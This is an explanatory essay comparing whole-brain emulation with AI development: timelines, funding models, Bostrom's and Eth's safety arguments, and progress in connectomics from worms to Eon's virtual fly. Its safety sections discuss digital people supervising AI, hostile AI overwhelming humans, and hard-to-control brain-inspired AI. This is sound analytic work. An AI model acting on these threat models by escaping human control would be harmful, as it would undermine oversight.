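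Hanson's more recent writing does little to revive the timing argument. In his post *AI is Acceleration*, he says recent events have taught people little about AI's effects on society. He still mentions emulations, alongside AI, as workers whose numbers could grow very fast. Most of the 12 posts in his blog's *Archive* from 18 September to 26 October 2026 concern morality and cultural change, and none has emulation in its title.

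### Koene's hedge

Koene's reason for working on emulation does not depend on AI taking centuries. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI soon. Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and expected it to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered only 1–1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best.

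Aschenbrenner thought that much of this growth could happen only once. Companies can raise their spending on a single computing cluster to between $100 billion and $1 trillion, but after that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, another tenfold increase would take about 116 years. Designers can get easy gains by specialising chips for AI, but only once. Algorithms would also improve more slowly once most talented people were already working on them. He concluded that AGI would probably come within five to ten years, but that otherwise it might be a long way off.

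Koene considers the possibility that human-level AI is a long way off. If a $1 trillion cluster still isn't enough, he argues, it will be cheaper to hire human researchers than to keep scaling up AI to replace them. Developers would then need new ideas, which "may very well have to come from the human brain". He recommends emulation over neuroscience in general because emulation would require researchers to learn how the brain combines several different algorithms. They could also test their explanations on the circuits of a particular brain by following a single thought from beginning to end.

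The burst will almost certainly end. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept increasing their capital spending by 84% a year, it would exceed the world's present output within nine years. It is much less clear whether AI will reach human level before the burst ends. Koene expected the answer within a few years of 2024. Spending is still rising and models are still improving, so nobody can yet say that the burst has failed.

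His weakest premise is that the missing ideas would have to come from the brain, since critics such as LeCun and Marcus look for them elsewhere. AI developers would also still make some progress during a slowdown. Even if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, chips that improved at the best pace of Moore's law would give them ten times as much computing power every seven to ten years.

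Koene's conclusion also leaves open which technology will come first. He hopes that brain research would rescue AI, which could lead to brain-inspired AI before anybody had emulated a whole brain. He doesn't predict that the burst will fall short. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2035 could still want to fund emulation research for the remaining 10%. Supporting emulation research as a hedge is therefore poor evidence that someone expects emulation to come first.

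### What emulation would need to come first

Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled for a long time, if governments stopped AI development, or if somebody funded emulation on the scale of AI.

For emulation to come first, a stall in AI progress would have to last until all the remaining work on emulation was done. Emulation would benefit most if AI stalled after becoming very useful in the laboratory but before reaching human level, because researchers would keep the better tools. A stall caused by a chip shortage or a financial crash would help much less, since emulation research also needs chips and money.

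An international halt to AI development would need to last as long as such a stall and leave emulation alone. If governments enforced it by restricting access to large computers, emulation researchers would need an exemption. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted brain models from forbidden AI, which could be difficult while the brain models were incomplete. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in AI, so a developer might use a brain project to get round the ban. Governments that feared AI enough to stop it might not want digital people either.

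Emulation's supporters can probably do more about funding than about any other condition. Hanson says research progress, where people have measured it, grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation. By Hanson's rule, 5,000 would work about three times as fast and finish a century's work in about 32 years. With 50,000 people it would take ten years, but that is hard to believe because they would first have to train, build microscopes and emulate smaller animals.

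The tenfold expansion looks affordable, since ten times Schons's estimate for basic neuroscience would be about $8 billion a year, or roughly 1% of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. But if the expansion began now and cut the time needed from a century to 32 years, the first human emulation would run in about 2058. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2042. Unless emulation is much closer than a century away, a tenfold increase in funding would probably put it first only if AI were also delayed for a long time.

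## The view that emulation should be sped up to arrive alongside AI

Some researchers think people can choose whether human-level AI or whole-brain emulation arrives first. They mostly accept that AI will come first if nobody intervenes, but hope a concerted effort could bring emulation forward far enough to make AI safer. Emulation would have to arrive before people had handed the important decisions to AI, or soon enough afterwards to help correct mistakes.

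Critics of this view warn that, whether or not emulation is possible, researchers would learn a great deal about the brain while trying to copy one, and AI developers could use those discoveries first.

### The case for a faster start

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to discuss emulation and AI safety. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, co-chaired the meeting. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), people had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that AI might be too. By 2023 many of them expected AI sooner, and some wondered whether they could speed up emulation enough to matter. They reasoned that software copied from a human brain would share human values and could help protect people from AI that did not.

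The institute set three conditions for this plan. AI must not be about to arrive, a concerted effort must be able to greatly speed up emulation, and the effort must not create other serious risks. The first condition has become harder to meet since 2023, because several forecasters now expect AI sooner.

Speakers at the workshop disagreed widely about how long emulation would take. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that someone could upload a human brain within five years, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The memo on emulation and the AI transition, written three years later, estimates that a one-year scan would cost about $4 billion. Another group at the workshop wanted a model that included the brain's non-neuronal cells, and expected it to take 50 years.

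David Dalrymple (known as davidad) built his plan around AI arriving in ten years. He would combine expansion microscopy with experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory). AI would then fill in whatever the images did not show. A different team proposed a "lo-fi" mouse upload for about $10 million. They would record video and sound throughout a mouse's life, train a neural network to behave like the mouse, and check the result against a scan of the animal's wiring. Both plans would save time by using machine learning in place of some knowledge of the brain.

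The participants voted for their favourite projects, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Most also wanted a new edition of the roadmap. Niccolò Zanichelli, who spoke at the workshop, later co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field. Companies are also pursuing this goal. Eon Systems, which has built a model of a fly's brain, says it wants to let humans keep up with AI.

### What digital people could do for AI safety

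Digital people are emulated humans who can think, learn and work. Their most obvious use would be supervising AI. Developers want people to check what their systems do, but people are slow and expensive, and a capable model produces far more work than they can read. Digital people might check more of it if they ran faster than biological people and could copy themselves. Foresight Institute also mentions using them to give feedback during training, when developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

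Supporters also expect digital people to narrow the gap in power between humans and AI. An AI system can work day and night, copy itself and run on thousands of computers. A society in which some humans could do the same would be harder for a hostile AI to overwhelm. It would probably also police its computers more carefully, since a criminal with a stolen copy of a digital person could force it to work or reveal secrets. Inspectors looking for stolen copies could also look for rogue AI.

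A weaker argument is that companies would invest less in AI if digital people could do the same jobs. Digital people would still need rest and might have legal rights, so employers would have reasons to keep developing AI. If digital people made the economy grow much faster, companies could spend a smaller share of their income on AI and still spend more in total.

The supervision argument requires digital people to be trustworthy, and the memo's author doubts that the early ones would be. If their plasticity rules were faulty, they might behave as if drunk or mentally ill. Developers can also inspect and test a language model much more thoroughly than they can a person. The author estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed on current hardware, so a few emulations would not add much supervision.

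A team might still want one or two emulations to study how a human brain forms and weighs its values. The memo's author replies that language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview and test living people without killing them. Some people would also rather delay emulation on moral grounds, even if speeding it up would make AI safer, because anyone with enough computers and a stolen file could make many copies of a digital person and torment them.

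### Bostrom's two objections

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers whether to promote emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the online reading guide, his first objection is that emulation research and brain-inspired AI depend on much of the same knowledge. If a laboratory worked out how the cortex stores a new memory without disturbing old ones, an AI developer could build that method into a program straight away, while the emulation team would still have the rest of the brain to copy.

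Bostrom regards brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous possible outcome. Its developers would have copied mechanisms they only partly understood, so it would be harder to control than AI they had designed entirely themselves. It would also lack the compassion and other restraints that an emulation of a whole person might keep.

Bostrom is not convinced that a complete emulation would be very safe either. People know how humans behave but know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. An emulation might be good enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to keep the original person's values, and human values are not always admirable. Emulations might bring slower change than AI if they were only faster and more numerous than people, not cleverer. Slower change would give people more time to respond, but many rival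 powers would then be more likely to hold the technology, which he thinks is dangerous.

His second objection is that emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. Engineers could eventually build AI more capable than any emulation, because they would not have to keep the brain's design. If emulation came first, the world would have to get through its arrival and then AI's. If AI came first and people survived it, emulation would add little danger.

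Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe when biological humans develop it, and the arrival of emulation carries a 5% risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if emulations reduce the risk from AI to below about 16%. Bostrom gave reasons to think they might. AI would cause less of a shock in a world that already had fast digital minds, and it may be easier to control if its controllers' abilities are closer to its own. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he could not tell whether this outweighed the danger of adding a second.

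According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation looks better to someone who:

- doubts that humans will work out how to control highly capable AI;
- worries less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, and a world with many rival powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive close together;
- wants superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive neither very early nor very late.

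The expectation that AI and emulation will arrive close together probably matters because a push for emulation can change which comes first only if the gap is small. If AI were due in 2035 and emulation in 2060, an effort that halved the remaining time would bring emulation forward to 2043, still eight years after AI. Bostrom was writing when close arrival seemed easier to imagine. Someone who now expects AI within ten years and emulation in the second half of the century does not meet his condition, however worried they are about AI.

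### Eth's comparison of the three routes

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted much of Bostrom's argument but still preferred that emulation come first. He compared AI built from the ground up, brain-inspired AI, and an emulation of a particular person. As a design becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and harder to align with the values its developers choose. But once it is very close to a human brain, it starts to have human values of its own. Safety therefore falls and then rises as designs become more brain-like, which Eth draws as a J-shaped curve with brain-inspired AI at the bottom and emulation at the top.

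He agreed that AI would eventually follow emulation and that its arrival would be the more dangerous transition, but he thought emulations would be able to manage it better than biological humans. If the first people to be copied were unusually intelligent and ethical, they could work on AI safety at high speed and produce far more feedback for training AI than biological people can. Psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in humans and could screen emulations in the same way. A dangerous emulation would also be easier to stop than a dangerous AI, because it would start with human abilities and a brain that is difficult to improve quickly.

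Eth noticed that people might choose the first emulations for their ethics, but in the economy Hanson describes, employers would choose later ones for their profitability. Hanson expects such workers to be careful and law-abiding, which would help, but he also expects fierce competition, which could push companies to skip safety work on AI. The speed Eth relies on is also uncertain. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, which is about 200 times the limit in the memo.

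Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. This condition is demanding. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 15% if emulation comes first, 20% if ordinary AI does, and 30% if brain-inspired AI does. An effort that raised the chance of emulation coming first by ten percentage points, and lowered the chance for ordinary AI by the same amount, would reduce the overall risk by half a point. If the effort also shifted five points from ordinary AI to brain-inspired AI, the overall risk would not fall at all.

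Eth proposed to meet the condition by funding nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. He expected the probes to help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. He believed an emulation would almost certainly need them, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and electron microscopes show only dead tissue. Brain-inspired AI could probably do without them, since its developers can invent a substitute for any mechanism they do not understand.

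Probes would also help brain-inspired AI, which might then overtake ordinary AI. Eth expected emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together because they share so much science, and ordinary AI to arrive at some other time. A few years' advantage would therefore be more likely to change whether emulation or brain-inspired AI came first than whether either came before ordinary AI. The growth of ordinary AI since 2017 makes it even less likely that probes would put brain-inspired AI ahead of it, and just as unlikely that they would put emulation ahead.

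His recommendation also depends on a disputed view of what emulation requires. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could combine scans of dead brains with experiments on living cells, and the memo takes the same approach. If they are right, emulation does not need the probes, and funding them would no longer clearly favour emulation over brain-inspired AI. The comparison of the three routes could still hold.

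### The case that emulation research does net harm

The essay from the first section that calls emulation research net harmful turns Bostrom's worry about spillover into a general argument against the field. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, because a digital person could improve their own abilities and perhaps stop others from building dangerous AI, but that the research needed to get there would be harmful. In the author's view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and most projects that made real progress would end up in that range.

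The argument depends on some parts of the brain being harder to copy than others. Some cell types are common and others rare, some signals last milliseconds and others days, and some regions are easier to reach with instruments. Researchers will therefore solve some parts long before the rest. In this argument, a partial brain emulation is anything that captures some of what makes a brain powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. A partial emulation with no power is little progress towards a whole one, but AI developers will use any that has power, and they have more money and practice than anyone else at turning such ideas into products.

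Machine learning makes the problem worse. Dalrymple's plan and the "lo-fi" mouse both use it to fill in what researchers cannot measure. A network trained this way may perform well without working the way a brain does. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds and then drifts, because its learning rules are not human. Its makers would have built a capable AI from parts modeled on the brain, but without the human values that were supposed to make it safe. They would also have shown AI companies how to do the same.

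Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI safety, stressed confidentiality at the 2023 workshop. The essay's author doubts that a large project needing many specialists over many years could keep its results secret until it finished. The author also doesn't think a team could copy the brain without understanding it, since every practical plan saves effort by finding out which details matter.

A team could also leave out plasticity, the feature of the brain most useful to AI developers. Language models can already do much of what a brain model with fixed connections could do, so the team would avoid the danger but lose most of the benefit.

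The author allows some exceptions. Research that only maps brains, without trying to discover how they learn, may be helpful on balance. If a company had already worked out the brain's learning methods, emulation researchers could reveal hardly anything more harmful, so a race to finish a human emulation might make sense. The author adds that these opinions are recent and that neuroscience is not their field.

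Mapping may do little to bring emulation's date forward, even though it looks like a good compromise. According to the memo, functionalisation is the step that would hold up an emulation once advanced AI was available, while researchers could scan mouse brains and build microscopes in parallel. If both authors are right, mapping is the research least likely to speed up either AI or emulation.

### What neuroscience contributes to AI now

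Spillover would matter more if AI developers were already drawing heavily on neuroscience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of specialists in both fields, claims that AI's major leaps have a "common origin: neuroscience". It traces deep learning to early models of neurons, and links attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight earlier words by importance, to how the cortex gives some inputs more resources than others.

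The memo reviews 20 important innovations and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author counts neuroscience as a direct cause of only two: the idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional network, a design for processing images, in 1989. Five more, including attention, have a weak connection, meaning that engineers would plausibly have found them anyway. The remaining 13 have no meaningful connection to neuroscience, including training on human feedback and transformers, the design behind today's language models.

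The two accounts agree about much of the history but disagree about causes. Temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program improves its predictions as it goes along, shows why causes are hard to establish. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, having derived it from behavioural psychology and mathematics. In 1997, brain researchers found that dopamine cells behave much as the method would predict. The resemblance makes the method look borrowed from the brain, but AI developers did not learn it by studying brains.

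Even the founding idea of the neural network owed little to accurate knowledge of the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls the early model of neurons behind it "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. This helps emulation's supporters in one way, because it suggests AI developers don't need the precise measurements emulation would produce. But it also suggests that a rough hint from neuroscience can be enough to start a major technology.

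The essay argues that this history does not weaken the warning. So little neuroscience has reached AI, it says, because neuroscientists have not yet understood enough for anyone to use. The warning is about a project close to success, and nobody has run one.

Investors have begun to fund attempts to improve AI by studying the brain. Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company wants to build models that use far less electricity and keep learning after release. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures that may play a key role in how the cortex processes information. It reportedly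 expects a breakthrough within five years.

The Astera Institute, a research funder, has committed even more money. In December, Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) then promised over $1 billion for brain-inspired AI over the coming decade.

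If Astera's two pledges do not overlap and Flourish spends its money over five years, the two organisations will together spend about $260 million a year. According to the memo, funding for emulation itself is in the low tens of millions. People who want to use the brain's methods in AI may therefore already have about ten times as much money as people who want to copy a brain. That strengthens the essay's claim that somebody would use partial results quickly. It also means that an extra emulation project would be a smaller share of the danger.

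These investments weaken the memo's argument that AI companies would pay for neuroscience if they found it useful. Still, $260 million a year is tiny compared with the largest technology companies' capital spending. The money is also evidence only of what investors hope for, and none of it has yet produced a leading AI system.

### The memo's estimate of the spillover

The memo estimates how much sooner AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. Its author guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, though the single most likely value is zero. The $100 million would add about 7% to a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The estimate falls to 0.2 days with lower guesses and rises to about four days with higher ones.

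The result of the calculation does not depend on when AI arrives. If AI is further away, there is more progress left for neuroscience to influence, but the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before then, and the two effects cancel.

The estimate stays within hours or days even if some of its inputs are far off. The memo gives several figures for yearly spending on basic neuroscience, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion depending on what counts. Combined with the 3% guess, these figures give an answer between about seven hours and just over two days.

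It is much more sensitive to the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as the average dollar spent on neuroscience. The essay's author rejects this assumption because emulation researchers set out to copy the mechanisms that make brains intelligent, and most neuroscientists do not. The memo allows for a sudden breakthrough by assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience will supply a missing idea that brings AI forward by five years. This raises neuroscience's share of progress from 3% to 10%, but the memo still gives every dollar spent on neuroscience equal credit.

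If instead one well-run $100 million project had a 1% chance of finding such an idea, it would bring AI forward by 18 days on average, more than 20 times the memo's central figure. Nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low. The memo makes a good case that ordinary emulation funding would hardly affect when AI arrives, but it covers unusually successful projects less thoroughly, and those are the kind that both supporters and critics of emulation have in mind.

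### What early funding would gain

The benefit of early funding may be just as small. The memo's author thinks emulation could affect the transition to advanced AI only if governments agreed to halt further AI development and maintained the halt until an emulation was ready. Early funding would help if it was what got the emulation ready before the halt collapsed.

Let T be the time researchers need to finish an emulation after the halt begins. The memo uses 12 months, assuming they have help from very advanced AI. Let D be the time that earlier funding saves, which the memo estimates at 0.3 months, or about nine days, for $100 million. Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses, which we assume is constant, so a halt that has lasted ten months is as likely to fail in the next month as one that has just begun.

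The chance that the halt is still in force at month T is exp(−hT). The chance that it fails during a short period of length D is about hD. The funding matters only if the halt lasts almost until the emulation is ready and then collapses within those few days, so the chance that it matters is about

h·D·exp(−hT).

This chance is small if the halt is very fragile, because the halt will almost certainly collapse long before anyone finishes an emulation. It is also small if the halt is very stable, because the emulation will be ready in time with or without the funding. The chance is highest at h = 1/T, when the average halt lasts as long as the emulation takes. Then exp(−hT) equals 1/e, and the formula gives D/(eT). With the memo's numbers, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

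| Average length of halt (1/h) | Chance the halt lasts 12 months | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Nobody can expect the halt to have the ideal length, so the memo's author settles on about 0.3%.

The highest possible value depends only on D as a share of T. The funding saves a fortieth of the time needed, so it can make little difference whatever happens to the halt. If it saved three months out of twelve, the best case would rise to about 10%. D therefore matters more than any other part of the calculation, and its value is largely a guess. The author supposes that if AI is ten years away, everything the emulation field does before then will save two months, and that an extra $100 million would account for about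 15% of that. The total is so low because advanced AI could quickly redo most of the earlier work, and because the author believes functionalisation cannot get far without such AI.

A constant collapse rate is convenient but not very realistic. A treaty might come up for renewal on a fixed date, or weaken as cheaper chips make cheating easier. If the halt were likely to end in a particular month, and the emulation were due just afterward, nine days could matter much more. Funders could not know this years in advance, so it gives them little reason to change their plans.

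To decide whether the money is well spent, the author also estimates a 1% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and the world would agree to a halt, both together. The author assumes that, in that case, having an emulation before the halt collapsed would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and 10% gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million.

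A three-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe is small, but not obviously worthless. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, the reduction would save about 25,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. This estimate leaves out any harm from spillover, and two of its three factors are little more than guesses. The benefit per dollar also falls quickly as spending rises. The author expects $10 million to save 0.15 months and $1 billion to save only 0.5 months. On these numbers, $10 million might be a reasonable use of charitable money, but $1 billion would not be.

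All of this assumes that researchers could use very advanced AI during the halt. If governments banned its use in laboratories as well, finishing an emulation might take 20 years instead of one, and nobody could quickly redo the earlier work. If early funding saved two of those years, the chance that the funding mattered could reach about 4%, but only if the average halt lasted about 20 years.

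## How far brain emulation has got

What a funding push or a halt in AI development could achieve depends on how much work on emulation remains. Nobody has yet emulated an animal's brain. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm C. elegans and the fruit fly, recordings of most of the neurons in a larval fish, and models that reproduce a few behaviours. They do not yet have all three for any one species.

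Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the five species that matter most to this work. The table shows where each stood in September 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half, for minutes | 136 neurons that steer a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, but too blurred to separate every cell | About 127,000 simple neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
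| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000, about once a second | Small circuits, and forecasts of activity |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million, near the surface | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About a hundred | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring |

### The worm

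White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and pieced the map together from five worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, even though mostly the same neurons touch in both. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for a model.

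Recording the worm's neurons has proved harder than mapping them, because the worm wriggles. According to Schons, its head swings nearly twice its diameter every second, and no software can follow all the shapes its body makes. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images a second.

In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the activity of its neurons. They used light to activate individual neurons, recorded the responses of others in the head, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 of these chemicals, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no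 model that includes them.

The most complete digital worm, BAAIWorm, dates from 2024. Its 136 neurons have 14 kinds of ion channel, the pores that carry electric current into and out of a cell. The neurons drive a virtual body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. The modellers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings of real ones. They estimated the properties of the rest from similar cells, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity looked realistic.

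Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Critics who ask why there is still no convincing digital worm have a point. For nearly 40 years, researchers have had the worm's wiring and a fast enough computer, but not enough measurements of what its neurons do. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. A complete map of a human brain could likewise give researchers the wiring without enough measurements of what the neurons do.

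### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fly's brain, with more than 50 million synapses. People had spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing. Another team has since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male, which together contain about 166,000 neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model the same year. Each digital neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when its charge passes a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

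w(i,j) = W × s(i) × n(i,j).

Here n(i,j) is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, taken from the map. The sign s(i) is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Other researchers had predicted these signs from images of the neurons' synapses. W is a single number for the whole brain, and the only one the team had to fit. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

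They then stimulated other taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. They checked which neurons became active, what happened when they silenced particular cells, and whether switching on a cell was enough to trigger a behaviour. The model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. The model also revealed that one type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, which researchers had not known. A companion study used the model to work out how flies stop walking.

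This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can predict behaviour. The team could hardly have got 164 results right by adjusting a single number. But the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, while a living brain is always active. The model also has no hunger, hormones or learning. It includes 91% of the brain's neurons, which narrowly passes Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a "whole brain", but Schons considers it far from a complete virtual fly. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, so its praise for his model is not independent.

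Recordings of activity in the fly's brain are much less detailed than the brain's map. Flies breathe through air-filled tubes that run through the brain and distort the light a microscope needs. One team surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in their images was about 10 micrometres deep, and most of the cell bodies are only 2–6 micrometres across, so neighbouring cells blurred together. Zanichelli and colleagues still list recording neural activity and mapping the whole nervous system in the same fly as a future project.

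### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch nearly its whole brain at once. For a 2025 dataset called ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues held a larva's head still, showed it moving patterns and flashes of light, and recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours. They also imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Once somebody traces its wiring, the fish will be the first vertebrate with both a connectome and a recording of most of its neurons.

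In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome "in a year or so". The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, did not mention the connectome's release when it summarised the field's progress in May 2026. A different team finished imaging another larva's whole brain in 2022, and people were still correcting the tracing in 2025.

The ZAPBench recording has only one image a second, so it misses most individual firings, since the fastest neurons in the larva fire about a hundred times a second. A newer method detects voltage directly and takes more than 200 images a second. It has covered a quarter to a third of the brain, but in only one fish.

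ZAPBench tested how well machine learning could predict a fish's future brain activity. Predictions were better one step ahead than over longer periods, and training on two other fish as well did not improve them. Another team had more success combining data from different fish. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in one larva's brainstem and used the wiring to predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. The predictions matched recordings from 20 other larvae. This is mildly encouraging for a generic emulation, but the circuit is small and does a simple job.

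### What a map costs

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, in 2025 dollars. At those prices, the worm's 300 neurons cost about $5 million to map, and a zebrafish larva's 100,000 cost about $10 million. The $100 figure is partly an estimate, because nobody had finished correcting a whole zebrafish map when Zanichelli and colleagues calculated it.

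At $100 per neuron, a mouse's brain would cost $7 billion to map and a human's $8.6 trillion. The true cost with the same methods would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Mapping a human connectome would therefore require the price to fall much further, mostly through automating the corrections.

### Mice and people

The largest set of matching data on wiring and activity comes from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons there over six days, then imaged the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had corrected the software's tracings of about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. Other teams are now trying to map ten cubic millimetres, which is 2–3% of a mouse's brain.

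Mapping a whole mouse brain mainly takes time and money, but recording the activity of all its neurons may be physically impossible because microscopes can't see far into living tissue. The largest recording so far covered a million neurons, about 1.4% of the mouse's total, at only two images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues don't foresee any technology that could record every neuron. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse must therefore infer how most of its neurons behave from their shape, wiring and chemistry.

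Simulations of the mouse brain cover small regions. The Allen Institute simulated a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The modellers adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Researchers later measured electric currents in the same part of real mouse brains and found that the model, despite its realistic firing rates, did not reproduce them. They had to adjust the model's connections again.

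Machine learning can predict some brain activity without a wiring map, but this is simulation rather than emulation. Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings of mice watching films, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to films the mice had not yet seen.

Human data are far scarcer. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, and came from a patient undergoing surgery for epilepsy. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but the team had corrected the software's reconstructions of only 104 when it published the data. Surgeons can record up to about 100 neurons at once with a fine probe, usually for 10–20 minutes during an operation. The methods that light up neurons in animals require genetic changes that doctors can't ethically make in people.

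The largest brain model by number of neurons is of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so about five minutes of brain activity must have taken ten hours to simulate. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, but MRI can't show individual synapses. The simulated neurons had an average of 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

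The Fudan model shows that a supercomputer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It is little evidence of how close anybody is to emulating a human brain, because its makers did not know how the neurons they were modelling connect. The fly model is much closer to an emulation, though it has less than a 600,000th as many neurons.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Lights flicker across a picture of a fly brain beside the fly. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and its posts drew millions of views.

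Eon Systems explained its method on 10 March in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined several published models. For the brain, they used the model by Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering. They added Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and moves according to simulated physics.

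The combined system runs in a loop. When virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae, the program activates touch neurons in the brain model. It calculates how activity spreads through the brain over the next 15 milliseconds, then reads the output of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. If the ones that trigger grooming are active, the program makes the body groom. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

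Software separate from the brain model moves the legs. Its developers had trained it to imitate walking flies. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands down from the brain, and circuits in the nerve cord turn those commands into steps. Eon used a handful of these command neurons and left out the nerve cord. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. They also described the activity in the visual system as "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

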